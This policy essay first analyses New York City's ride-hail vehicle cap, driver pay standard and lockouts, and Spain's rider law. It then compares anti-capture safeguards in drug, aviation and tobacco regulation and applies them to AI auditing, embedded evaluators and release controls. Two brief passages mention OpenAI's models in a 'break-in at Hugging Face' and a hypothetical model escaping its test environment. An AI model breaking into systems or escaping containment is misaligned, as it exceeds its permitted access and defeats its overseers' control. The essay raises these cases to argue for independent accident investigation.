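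The cap was easy to enforce because New York already required for-hire drivers, vehicles and dispatch companies to hold licenses. The city's Taxi and Limousine Commission only had to stop issuing most new vehicle licenses. In most American cities, people could drive for Uber in their own cars without a commercial license, so officials had no such licenses to withhold. The council also gave the commission lasting power to regulate the number of licenses, and the commission used it to extend the cap in August 2019.

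By February 2026 the city had 103,618 licensed for-hire vehicles, 14 percent fewer than in August 2019, according to the NYC Taxi and Limousine Commission's *February 2026 For-Hire Vehicle License Review* (2026). Passengers do not seem to have suffered much, since the average wait for an Uber or Lyft in January 2026 was 5.4 minutes, within the range of 4.5 to 6.6 minutes recorded since 2018.

The drivers' alliance has defended the cap against the city as well as the companies. In 2023 the city planned to issue unlimited licenses for electric cars. The alliance sued, and within days a judge temporarily blocked the plan, according to Streetsblog NYC's *Judge Blocks City From Its Plan to Issue Unlimited EV Uber/Lyft Licenses* (2023).

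Drivers who do not own a licensed car pay for this scarcity. One told the NYC Taxi and Limousine Commission in a survey that renting a car with a license cost $3,000 a month. Another asked the commission not to issue any more licenses because there were already too many drivers.

### How the pay standard covers waiting

Uber had a serious argument against minimum pay. In a working paper, Jonathan Hall, an Uber economist, and John Horton argued that higher pay attracts more drivers, who then have to share the available passengers and spend more time waiting. Hourly earnings would eventually fall back to where they started. Parrott and his fellow economist Michael Reich, whom the commission hired to study drivers' pay, took this into account and concluded that a pay rule also had to discourage companies from signing up too many drivers.

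*An Earnings Standard for New York City's App-Based Drivers* (Parrott and Reich, 2018) gave the city evidence that drivers needed help. According to the NYC Taxi and Limousine Commission's summary (2023), the report found that 85 percent of drivers earned less than the equivalent of the $15 minimum wage, and 40 percent had incomes low enough to qualify for Medicaid, public health insurance for poor people.

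The standard sets a minimum for each trip:

Minimum pay = (miles × base rate per mile ÷ share of miles with a passenger) + (minutes × base rate per minute ÷ share of time with a passenger)

The rate per mile covers the cost of the car, and the rate per minute pays for the driver's work. Both shares are averages across all the city's Uber and Lyft drivers. The table's example is a 7.5-mile, 30-minute trip at the rates that took effect in August 2025. The figures come from the NYC Taxi and Limousine Commission's *Notice of Promulgation* (2025) and *Driver Pay Rates*, except the base rate per minute, which is calculated from the other two numbers in its row.

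| | Base rate | Share with a passenger | Rate after dividing | Pay for the trip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance (7.5 miles) | $0.850 a mile | 68.5% | $1.241 a mile | $9.31 |
| Time (30 minutes) | $0.351 a minute | 53.3% | $0.659 a minute | $19.77 |
| Total | | | | $29.08 |

The base rates alone would pay the driver $16.91. But a typical driver who spends 30 minutes with a passenger spends another 26 minutes waiting or driving to the pickup, and covers about 3.5 extra miles. The formula divides the base pay for time and distance by the shares of minutes and miles that drivers spend with passengers, so she earns the base rates for all 56 minutes and 11 miles. After expenses, she keeps $19.77, or about $21 an hour. California's Proposition 22, by contrast, doesn't guarantee drivers any pay for time spent waiting.

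The same trip paid $23 under the original rates, and an inflation adjustment in March 2026 brought it to about $30.

The formula protects drivers only on average. It sets a minimum for each trip, not each hour, so a driver who waits longer than average earns less than $21 an hour. It also uses a single cost of 85 cents a mile for owners and renters. In 2025 the commission estimated that a gasoline car cost owners 75 cents a mile to run and renters $1.03, so the formula allows owners 10 cents a mile more than their costs and renters 18 cents less.

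### What happened to pay

*New York City's Gig Driver Pay Standard* (Koustas, Parrott and Reich, 2020) analyzed nearly 500 million trips that the companies reported to the city. In June 2019, four months after the standard took effect, drivers averaged $30.75 an hour before expenses, 8.8 percent more than the $28.27 they averaged a year earlier. Pay per trip rose by $1.33. The study multiplied that increase by the year's 255.8 million trips to estimate that drivers gained $340 million in 2019.

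That total counts the whole increase as an effect of the standard, although the vehicle cap and a new state congestion charge took effect within months of it. Two of the study's three authors had helped design the standard. Their evidence on compliance is harder to dispute. Before the rule, the companies paid less than the later minimum on about half of trips. They met it on 96 percent of trips in the rule's first month and on 99 percent for the rest of 2019.

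Fares rose by 5.9 percent over the same year, but they also rose in Chicago, which had no pay standard. The companies absorbed part of the cost, as their average commission fell from 15 percent of the fare to 12.5 percent. Passengers' average wait fell by about a minute.

The commission reports larger gains since then. In *Testimony of Acting Commissioner Evan Hines* (Hines, 2026), it put full-time app drivers' median pay at about $61 an hour before taxes and expenses, up from $46 in 2019. But $46 is about 50% more than Koustas and colleagues found for 2019, so the commission probably counts fewer hours, perhaps by leaving out some waiting time. Inflation also accounts for much of the increase since 2019.

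### The lockouts

Uber and Lyft found a way to lower the minimum pay the formula required. Under the rule in force until 2025, the commission divided by 58 percent as long as drivers had carried passengers for at least 53 percent of their time in the previous calendar year. If that share fell below 53 percent, the commission would divide by the actual share instead. A drop from 53 to 52 percent would have raised minimum pay by 11.5 percent.

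Parrott and Reich expected the companies to keep the share up by taking on fewer drivers. According to the commission, in both 2019 and 2024 the companies instead added more drivers than they had work for, then blocked some of them from the app. Suppose 1,000 drivers are logged in and 500 have passengers, for a share of 50 percent. If the company locks out 100 of those waiting, the share rises to 56 percent, although no driver has carried an extra passenger. The 100 drivers earn nothing but still have to pay for their cars. Some drivers who were actually locked out reported losing nearly half their income.

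In a simulation, *Regulating Ride-Sourcing Markets* (2025) found that lockouts raised drivers' hourly income by 15 percent, to about 14.20 euros, under a moderate minimum wage. This is consistent with the drivers' complaints, because a driver can earn more per hour but less per week if she can't log in when she wants to work.

The commission changed the rule in June 2025. It fixed the two shares using data from a year without lockouts and said it would change them only through a public rulemaking. A company must now give a driver 72 hours' notice before keeping her off the app for a day. Once she has logged in, it must normally let her keep working for 16 hours. The fine is $500 for each violation, so a company that improperly locks out 1,000 drivers could be fined $500,000.

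Fixing the shares removed the reward for lockouts, but it also weakened companies' reason to limit hiring, because signing up too many drivers no longer automatically raises pay per trip. This makes the vehicle cap more important. In Seattle, the apps kept adding delivery drivers after a pay standard for them took effect in January 2024, according to the Center for New York City Affairs' *How New York Improved Worker Earnings*.

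### How the standard held up in court

Lyft sued over the original standard. It argued that Uber, as the larger company, could keep its drivers busier, which would give it an unfair advantage, according to *Regulating TNCs* (2019). The courts upheld the standard because the commission had supported it with facts and analysis. Uber had more success challenging a later increase in the per-mile rate. A court required the commission to explain its method more fully, and the commission adopted an updated version in March 2023.

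By 2025 the two sides were mostly arguing over figures. A study of drivers' costs that Uber paid for nearly matched the city's estimates for fuel and insurance but put the cost of buying a car at half the city's figure. The companies pointed out that the city had ignored cars' resale value. The commission accepted this and cut its proposed rate from 87.1 cents a mile to 85. Fewer than 5 percent of the drivers the city surveyed gave usable answers, which also weakens its figures, but the city had enough data of its own to judge the companies' objections.

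The commission still depends on politicians to appoint its members. In November 2026, Mayor Zohran Mamdani nominated three worker advocates to its board. The head of the drivers' alliance said the commission could not hold the companies accountable without a full board (NYC Mayor's Office, *Mayor Mamdani Nominates Three Worker Advocates to Fight for Taxi Drivers*, 2026).

### Spain's rider law

Spain went further than New York by making riders employees. Its Supreme Court had ruled for a rider in September 2020, and the 2021 law extended a presumption of employment to food delivery in general. Deliveroo left Spain days before the law took effect, putting more than 3,000 riders out of work. Social Europe's *Platforms put a spoke in the wheels of Spain's riders law* attributes the exit partly to the law and partly to Deliveroo's small market share.

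Glovo, Spain's largest delivery platform, stayed and resisted. It planned to hire about 2,000 of its roughly 12,000 riders and moved the rest to a new freelance model. Spain fined it 79 million euros in 2022 for failing to pay social security contributions, according to the Majorca Daily Bulletin's *Delivery Hero says Glovo riders in Spain to become employees* (2024), and fined it again in 2023. The labor ministry also accused it of giving work to immigrants without permits, according to ABC News' *Drivers for Spanish food delivery app Glovo will become full-time employees*.

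On December 2, 2024, Glovo's German owner, Delivery Hero, announced that the riders would become employees. It expected this to reduce its 2025 profit by about 100 million euros. At that annual rate, Glovo would have saved around 330 million euros by not employing them since the law took effect. WageIndicator's *Glovo decides to move to employment based model for delivery riders* (2024) reports that the company raised its estimate of what it might owe in contributions, fines and taxes to between 440 and 770 million euros. Even the low end exceeds the savings, although some of those claims may date from before the law.

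The 2022 fine alone was less than Glovo saved in a year by not complying, so it gave the company little financial reason to change. Glovo's incentive changed because the possible bill kept growing. Delivery Hero said it was acting to avoid legal uncertainties that would increase that bill. For Lyft in California, by contrast, delay was very probably cheaper than compliance.

Glovo's founder, Oscar Pierre, also faced a criminal investigation into possible labor law violations. He was due to appear before a Barcelona judge the day after the announcement (The Peninsula, 2024). It is impossible to tell whether the investigation or the growing bill mattered more.

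Glovo completed the change in mid-2025. By March 2026 it had about 21,000 couriers, according to Eurofound (2026), some of whom worked for subcontractors. That month it proposed laying off up to 750 riders in 60 smaller cities, where it said uneven demand made employing them unsustainable. Riders went on strike for three days in April, according to teleSUR's *Spain* (2026). In May the unions agreed to a plan covering 436 riders, about 2 percent of its couriers. As employees, the riders who lost their jobs were entitled to severance pay. Fairwork warns that low wages, subcontracting and opaque algorithms persist although employment has become the norm.

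### Why each country had a different fight

The conflict in New York was mostly over drivers' pay and the number of cars, while in Spain it was over employment status. *Regulating Uber* (Thelen, 2018) argues that a country's existing rules determine which part of Uber's business causes conflict, and therefore who joins the opposition. The table summarizes the paper's comparison of three countries.

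| | United States | Germany | Sweden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing rules | Cities limit taxis; health insurance and other benefits often depend on having an employer | Cities limit taxis; national associations represent the trade | Taxi market already deregulated; core benefits depend less on employment |
| Main conflict | Consumer choice against taxi protections | Unfair competition | Unpaid taxes |
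| Main opponents | Local taxi companies, with unions in some cities | Taxi associations and transport authorities | Taxi companies, unions and tax authorities |
| Outcome by 2018 | Most places changed their rules to suit Uber | Courts banned UberPop, and little of Uber remained | UberPop closed; Uber continued with licensed drivers under adapted rules |

American taxi companies fought Uber city by city, and the dispute over drivers' employment status dragged on in the courts while Uber grew. German taxi companies had national associations that could act quickly. Uber launched in Hamburg in July 2014 and faced an injunction within days, and by September a court had blocked it nationwide. Uber never recruited enough drivers in Germany to offer short waits, so it had few loyal customers to mobilize.

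The fight over Uber was different in Sweden because the taxi market was already open. The marketing head of Stockholm's oldest taxi company welcomed Uber as "good for the market." But drivers who didn't report their income threatened the taxes that pay for public benefits, so Uber's opponents could appeal to the public as taxpayers, while in America Uber appealed to the public as consumers.

Thelen tested this account against 631 newspaper articles. The taxi industry appeared in 58 percent of the German articles but 23 percent of the American ones. Tax authorities appeared in 28 percent of the Swedish articles but were not among the five most-mentioned groups in Germany or the United States. These counts show which conflicts the press covered, but not what caused them. Thelen uses interviews and case histories to argue that existing rules did. National rules also can't explain why New York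 kept its regulations while Austin lost its own; local licensing and state politics mattered too.

### What the lasting rules had in common

Five features recur in the rules that lasted, although Spain's law clearly had only three. The table adds two rules that the companies defeated or got suspended: AB 5, and a 2026 New York City law that required Uber and Lyft to give most drivers 14 days' notice before removing them from the app.

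| | New York cap and pay standard | Spain's rider law | AB 5 for app drivers | New York removal law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| License the regulator can refuse or withdraw | Yes | No | Not used | Yes |
| Regular data from the companies | Yes | Unclear | Limited | Yes |
| Public enforcer | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Penalties above the gain from delay | Probably | Eventually | No | Untested |
| Organized supporters | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
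| Result | In force | In force | Overridden by voters | Suspended by a court |

Licensing can determine whether a company or its regulator has to wait while they dispute a rule. Uber and Lyft obeyed New York's pay standard almost immediately, probably because they needed licenses to operate in a huge market, and Lyft had to sue to change the rule. In California, the attorney general had to sue to make the companies obey AB 5, and they operated as before while they appealed. The state's Public Utilities Commission had regulated ride-hailing since 2013, as the Economic Policy Institute notes, but AB 5 did not make the companies' permits depend on how they classified drivers.

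Public enforcement matters because individual workers can rarely afford a long legal fight. Uber's British drivers won *Aslam* at the UK Supreme Court but still had to bring new claims over waiting time. New York City officials, by contrast, obtained $131.5 million from DoorDash for delivery workers, as the NYC Mayor's Office announced in *Mayor Mamdani Wins Record $131.5 Million From DoorDash for Delivery Workers* (2026).

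AB 5 had public enforcers, union support and a legal test that the companies would probably have failed. Bigger penalties might have made them comply sooner, but would not have stopped them from taking Proposition 22 to the voters. New York State has no statewide citizens' initiative, and companies in Spain can't force a binding vote on a law. New York's legislature could have overridden the city, as Texas overrode Austin, but it had exempted the city from its ride-hailing law. So a rule may also need protection against being overridden by a higher authority that is friendlier to the companies. The EU's Platform Work Directive gives Spain's law some of this protection, because it now requires every member state to have a presumption of employment.

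New York's law on removing drivers shows that even a well-equipped regulator can lose. The council passed it over a mayor's veto, but in July 2026 a federal judge suspended it a week before it was due to take effect. The judge reasoned that the law severely impaired the companies' contracts while helping only a narrow class of drivers (Wiessner, *Uber, Lyft Win Court Block on NYC Law Requiring Notice*, 2026). The pay standard affected about half of all trips, which made it easier to defend as a rule for the whole trade. In January, another federal judge had refused to block the city's requirement that delivery apps suggest a tip of at least 10 percent (Bloomberg Law, *Doordash, Uber Fail to Stop NYC Law Requiring 10% Tip Prompt*, 2026).

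Four cases can't establish which features matter. Five yes-or-no features can combine in 32 ways, and New York and Spain differ in many ways the table leaves out. Explanations are also easy to find once the outcome is known, and the need for protection from a higher authority is one found that way. A better test would start with every pay or employment rule that platform firms opposed, much as Tzur compared the 40 largest American cities on legalization, and then count how many rules with each feature lasted.

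New York City may soon provide another case. In October 2026 Uber, Instacart and Amazon sued to block a similar law on removing delivery workers from apps, which is due to take effect in January 2027 (Lebowitz, 2026, *Mamdani Administration Battling Yet Another Suit By Delivery Apps Fighting Worker Protections*). Amazon says it removed about 2.9 percent of its delivery drivers, and Instacart about 5 percent of its workers in a year, so the companies can again argue that the law would help only a few workers.

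## Safeguards against industry influence in safety regulation

New York City could enforce its pay standard because Uber and Lyft needed its licenses. Regulators of drugs, aircraft and tobacco have faced richer companies for much longer, and those in each field have tried a different defense against industry influence.

### Drugs: approval before sale

In 1937 an American company sold an antibiotic dissolved in diethylene glycol, a poison, and about 100 people died. No law had required the company to test it. In response, Congress required companies in 1938 to send the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) evidence that a new drug was safe, but they could start selling it after 60 days if the agency did not object. Congress reversed that default in 1962, after the sedative thalidomide had caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly in Europe. Companies now have to wait for the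 FDA's approval and show in controlled trials that a drug works.

Whether a product can be sold by default matters most when evidence is missing. Suppose a company has tested a drug on 200 patients and the FDA wants results from 2,000. Under the 1938 law, the FDA had to act before a deadline to keep the drug off the market. Under the 1962 law, the company can't sell the drug until it has run the larger trial, so it has a reason to produce the evidence quickly, whereas a company that may sell until someone proves harm has a reason not to look for evidence of harm.

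In *Reputation and Power* (2010), the political scientist Daniel Carpenter traces much of the FDA's strength to its power to keep drugs off the market until it approves them. A company that wants approval for its next ten drugs will face the same agency for years, so it tends to accept the agency's demands even when it might win in court. Carpenter also credits the FDA's reputation for scientific rigor, which made politicians reluctant to attack it. His evidence is historical and lacks a comparison group, because the law requiring approval applied to every company at once.

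Requiring approval can also delay good drugs or keep them off the market. The economist Sam Peltzman calculated in 1973 that the number of new drugs had fallen by more than half after the 1962 law. It is harder to identify patients who died waiting for a good drug than patients killed by a bad one.

After complaints about slow drug reviews, drug companies began paying fees in 1992 to fund the FDA's reviews, and in return the agency accepted deadlines, at first 12 months for most applications and six for urgent ones. Carpenter and two colleagues reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2008 that approvals then bunched up just before the deadlines. They found that drugs approved in the two months before a deadline had 5.5 times the odds of later being withdrawn for safety reasons as drugs approved at other times.

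That estimate is imprecise because few drugs are withdrawn, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.3 to 27.8. FDA officials also disputed the data. But a 2012 study by Carpenter and other colleagues again linked approvals just before a deadline to more safety problems. Difficult drugs take longer to review, which could explain part of the pattern. Both studies concern the deadlines and do not show that the fees themselves did harm.

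### Aircraft: certification and investigation

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify a new aircraft before airlines can fly it. It has never had enough engineers to check every part, so it lets some of the manufacturer's employees approve work on the agency's behalf. For decades the FAA appointed these employees individually, and they reported to its engineers. Under a system Boeing adopted in 2009, the company selected them and they reported to its managers.

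Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the plane's nose down because of a false reading from a single sensor. Boeing had made MCAS more powerful late in development and had not told the FAA officials who decided what training pilots needed. A 2020 report by a House committee found that the FAA had delegated too much to Boeing. It cited an internal 2016 survey of Boeing employees who did work on the FAA's behalf, in which 39 percent of respondents said they perceived potential "undue pressure."

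Flying had become much safer during the decades when the FAA delegated work to manufacturers, and Boeing's concealment might have misled government engineers too. The crashes are therefore better evidence against letting a manufacturer manage its own certifiers than against delegation in general. Congress took a similar view in December 2020, when it passed a law that requires the FAA to approve the people companies choose for this work and forbids managers to interfere with them. In *Regulatory Markets*, a proposal for overseeing AI, Hadfield and Clark (2026) put more blame on the severe underfunding of the FAA's oversight, which government inspectors had reported repeatedly before the crashes.

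A different agency, the National Transportation Safety Board, investigates crashes but cannot write or enforce rules. In the mid-1970s Congress separated the board from the Transportation Department, which contains the FAA, because a regulator that approved a plane has a motive to blame the pilot. Manufacturers help the board's investigators establish the facts but do not take part in the analysis.

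In September 2019, the US National Transportation Safety Board reported that Boeing had tested pilots' responses to MCAS, the 737 MAX's automated flight-control software, without simulating the many alarms that the crews of the crashed planes faced. It asked the FAA to check for the same mistake in the testing of other airliners. The FAA would have had to criticize its own approval of the plane to reach the same conclusion. But nobody can say how much of aviation's safety record comes from keeping investigators separate from the regulator, since engines, radar and pilot training improved over the same period.

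AI has no such board, so outside researchers needed OpenAI's permission to study its models' break-in at Hugging Face.

### Tobacco: limits on contact

Article 5.3 of the World Health Organization's tobacco treaty, which took effect in 2005, requires governments to protect their tobacco-control policies from the industry's "commercial and other vested interests." Guidelines from 2008 advise officials to meet tobacco companies only when strictly necessary and in public where possible, to refuse their money, and not to accept voluntary codes in place of laws. More than 180 parties have joined the treaty, but the United States, which signed it, never ratified it.

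Governments follow the article unevenly. Advocacy groups publish a Global Tobacco Industry Interference Index, which scores countries on practices such as undisclosed meetings and industry-drafted policies. Of the 90 countries in the 2023 edition, more had worsened than improved since the previous one. Japan, whose government owns about a third of the country's largest tobacco company, scored badly. The Philippines banned unnecessary contact with the tobacco industry for its whole civil service in 2010, but an earlier law gives the industry a seat on the committee that oversees tobacco control.

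Campaigners produce the index, which measures how governments behave, not how many people smoke. Smoking has fallen in many countries that joined the treaty, but these countries also raised taxes and banned smoking indoors, so nobody has isolated the effect of limiting contact.

The guidelines assume that the tobacco industry's interests and public health cannot be reconciled. That is fair for a product that kills many of its regular users, but AI regulators need developers' expertise and access to their models, so a ban on unnecessary meetings would prevent few of them. Publishing a record of every meeting would be easier to apply to AI. Records of this kind revealed how platform firms had lobbied the European Commission.

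### Who chooses the auditor in Illinois

SB 315, a law from the Illinois General Assembly, requires large frontier developers to have yearly outside audits from 2028 and lets each developer choose and pay its auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment cannot depend on the results. The auditor may see everything it reasonably needs, but the developer can require it to work on site and forbid it to take notes.

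The audit covers compliance with the law's rules on safety frameworks and public reports, so an auditor could find that a company had faithfully followed a weak framework. The state receives a copy of the auditor's report, but the company first removes trade secrets and anything that might endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security. According to DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), no state body has an explicit right to see the full report, though the company must keep it for as long as it deploys a frontier model and for five years afterward.

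Even with the ban on tying payment to results, a developer that dislikes an auditor's report can hire someone else the next year. An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, shows how serious this problem can be. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) randomly divided 473 factories into two groups. One group kept the usual system. For the other, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a common fund, and had a second team recheck some of their readings. In the second year, they also paid auditors more for accurate work.

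Under the usual system, auditors reported many factories as just below the legal limit when their true pollution was higher. Auditors in the reformed group were 80 percent less likely to pass a factory that was over the limit, and the factories they audited cut their pollution. The researchers made all the changes together, so the experiment cannot show which mattered most. A pollution reading is easier to recheck than a judgment about an AI model's safety, so AI auditors probably have more room to please their clients.

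Illinois could copy part of this design at little expense. SB 315 already requires large developers to pay a state agency their share of the cost of administering the law. The legislature could let the agency collect the audit fees in the same way and assign the auditors itself.

### Evaluators who work inside the companies

Anthropic and OpenAI are bringing in outside evaluators before the audits in Illinois begin. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, would have access similar to employees'. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) adds that the team would get company equipment and workspace. OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

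| | METR at Anthropic | Assessors at OpenAI | Auditor under Illinois law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basis | Agreement | Agreements | State law, from 2028 |
| Who chooses the evaluator | Anthropic | OpenAI | The developer |
| What it examines | Risks, with employee-like access | A scope agreed with each group | Compliance with the law, including the company's own safety framework |
| What the company may remove | In the first report, any nonpublic information | Confidential information | Trade secrets and material that affects security or public safety |
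| Veto over publication | No | No, but it may ask for a delay | No; it must publish a redacted report within 30 days |

*Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reported that Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions. But Anthropic can redact evidence, and in November METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was protecting trade knowledge that rival developers could use to move faster.

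According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but that the true figure could be nearer 1.3 or 3 times. The work took METR the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff for 11 weeks. Outsiders cannot redo the analysis without the evidence Anthropic removed. Anthropic's reason for removing it is plausible, since details of how to speed up AI research would help its rivals, but a company could give the same reason for hiding something embarrassing.

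METR kept the right to disclose when its findings depended on redacted evidence, so readers know what they have to take on trust. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold, a conclusion Anthropic may not have welcomed. Redactions mattered less in a pilot earlier that year, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that, apart from the cases it noted, no company had redacted anything important to the report's conclusions.

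Before the arrangement began, SE Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR had too few staff and was too close to the industry, and that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR had. METR has disclosed that some of its employees have "strong social ties" to people at AI companies and that it shares a building with some of those companies' staff.

Money is less of a problem, because METR took no payment from Anthropic beyond free use of its models. But METR depends on Anthropic for access, and Anthropic could decline to invite it back after a harsh report. Anthropic's Dario Amodei has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but those supervisors act for an agency with legal powers, and a bank cannot remove them.

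### The White House Accord and federal control of releases

The federal government has asked companies to promise outside review. On September 29, 2026, Anthropic and other companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's name for AI of every kind), pledging among other things to work with independent auditors or evaluators. On December 3, the White House announced that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month and to form internal safety teams. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) gives January 31, 2027, as the date for minimum standards on internal controls.

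The companies will choose their auditors a month before the standards are due. They could pick firms that suit their existing practices and then press for standards that fit those practices. The accord's commitments are voluntary, so a company that breaks them risks embarrassment and the administration's displeasure, but the accord imposes no fine. Tobacco regulators learned to distrust voluntary codes because tobacco companies offered them in place of laws. The accord would be more useful if it prepared companies for a binding requirement such as the one in the FRONTIER Act.

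The administration has been more willing to use compulsion over model releases. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release, and stated that it created no licensing requirement. But on June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, and Anthropic could not restore them until July 1. OpenAI initially limited the release of another model, GPT-5.6, at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that this amounts to licensing in practice.

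Like drug approval, this control lets officials keep a product off the market before anyone proves that it has caused harm, but it lacks most of what makes drug approval defensible. The FDA applies a standard set by Congress, publishes guidance on the evidence it wants, gives reasons when it refuses a drug, and must defend the refusal in court if the company appeals. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about its framework for testing AI. Without published standards, outsiders cannot tell whether officials held back a model because it was dangerous or because its maker had offended them, or whether they cleared another as a favor.

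The 30-day limit could also rush government testers. FDA reviewers had months to decide, and their approvals still clustered just before the deadline. Testers examining a frontier model would be under more pressure, especially if they have no legal power to extend the review.

### Private regulators with a government license

Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, propose a way to get expert oversight without waiting for the government to hire the experts. In their "regulatory markets," the government would set required results, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, and license private regulators that could show they achieve them. Each AI company would have to buy the services of one licensed regulator, but could choose which one and could switch.

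One proposal describes how licensed testing of AI models might guard against biological weapons. The government would set a date by which every frontier developer must hire a licensed testing company. An expert group would grant licenses only to companies whose tests justify "high confidence" that a model does not help terrorists make certain toxins. The group would raise its requirements as testing methods improved.

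The case for this design rests on two weaknesses of existing regulation. Officials struggle to turn a law's broad aims into technical requirements. Hadfield and Clark argue that when industry bodies do it for them, private parties make choices that belong to voters. A market would attract investment and engineers to regulation while leaving its goals to elected governments. Officials might also find it easier to supervise five or ten regulators than 1,000 AI companies, and a regulator licensed in several countries could spare companies some duplicate tests.

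Dean Ball's *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* proposes an optional system. A developer that joined would submit to yearly audits, and in return victims could not sue it for harm that users caused by misusing its models. The developer would lose this protection if it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. It would remain liable for harm from its own use of a model, for example if the model escaped from its test environment.

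Companies would be tempted to choose the mildest regulator. Suppose one licensed regulator needs six weeks to test a model and another needs two. If a month's delay costs a developer $1 billion, choosing the faster regulator saves the developer almost $1 billion, far more than any difference in fees. American banks could also choose among regulators. In 2007 Countrywide, then the country's largest mortgage lender, moved to the Office of Thrift Supervision, which was funded by fees from the banks it supervised and had a reputation for leniency. Congress abolished the agency after the financial crisis.

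Hadfield and Clark argue that licensed regulators would compete on cost but not on quality, because the government would revoke the license of any that missed its targets. They acknowledge that governments might not pay for enough oversight. Before 2008, credit rating agencies had no formal government supervision and little liability for their errors, and they gave high ratings to securities that later collapsed. Ball proposes that if a regulator lost its license for negligence, every company it had certified would lose protection from lawsuits, which would give careful companies a reason to avoid lax regulators.

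Both answers depend on spotting a lax regulator in time. This is feasible for self-driving cars, which crash often enough for crash rates to be compared, but hard for catastrophes. If the yearly chance of a disaster is 1 percent under a lax regulator and 0.1 percent under a strict one, the lax one still has a 95 percent chance of a clean record after five years. The expert group's checks would have to reveal the difference before a disaster, which requires the government expertise that the design was meant to reduce the need for. Ball's penalty could also be hard to impose. With so few frontier developers, one regulator might certify most of them, and officials would hesitate to strip protection from most of the industry at once.

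Hadfield and Clark also concede that a market with only two or three customers cannot support much competition. A state may still try something similar, since DLA Piper notes that Virginia has told officials to study whether independent verification organizations are feasible.

### Which designs have the best evidence

The table ranks the designs by the strength of the evidence for them, not by how much good they might do.

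| Rank | Design | Best evidence | Use on AI in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Auditors whom the audited company neither chooses nor pays directly | Randomized experiment in Gujarat | Untested |
| 2 | Approval before sale, without tight deadlines | Six decades of drug regulation and two studies of deadlines | No statute; discretionary federal control only |
| 3 | Accident investigation separate from the regulator | Long record in aviation, but no way to isolate the effect | Untested |
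| 4 | Government control over a company's own certifiers | One well-documented failure, the 737 MAX | Untested |
| 5 | Limits on officials' contact with industry | Patchy compliance in tobacco control, effect unknown | Untested |
| 6 | Evaluators inside companies by agreement | A few reports from 2026 | In use, too early to judge |
| 7 | Competing private regulators | No full example; credit rating agencies are a warning | Untested |

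Requiring approval before sale would probably restrain a frontier company more than an independent audit would. It ranks second because nobody has tested it against an alternative, and because delays may do more harm in AI, where a year's wait could outlast a model's commercial life. A government could still require approval only for models that exceed a defined danger threshold.

Separate accident investigation is worth trying despite its middling rank, because it delays no product and would have been useful after the OpenAI break-in. A small federal board with the power to demand records could examine the next such incident without the company's permission.

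The first Illinois audits will add some evidence, but there are too few frontier developers for an experiment like the one in Gujarat. Until then, legislators setting rules for AI auditors will have to rely mostly on what happened in other industries.
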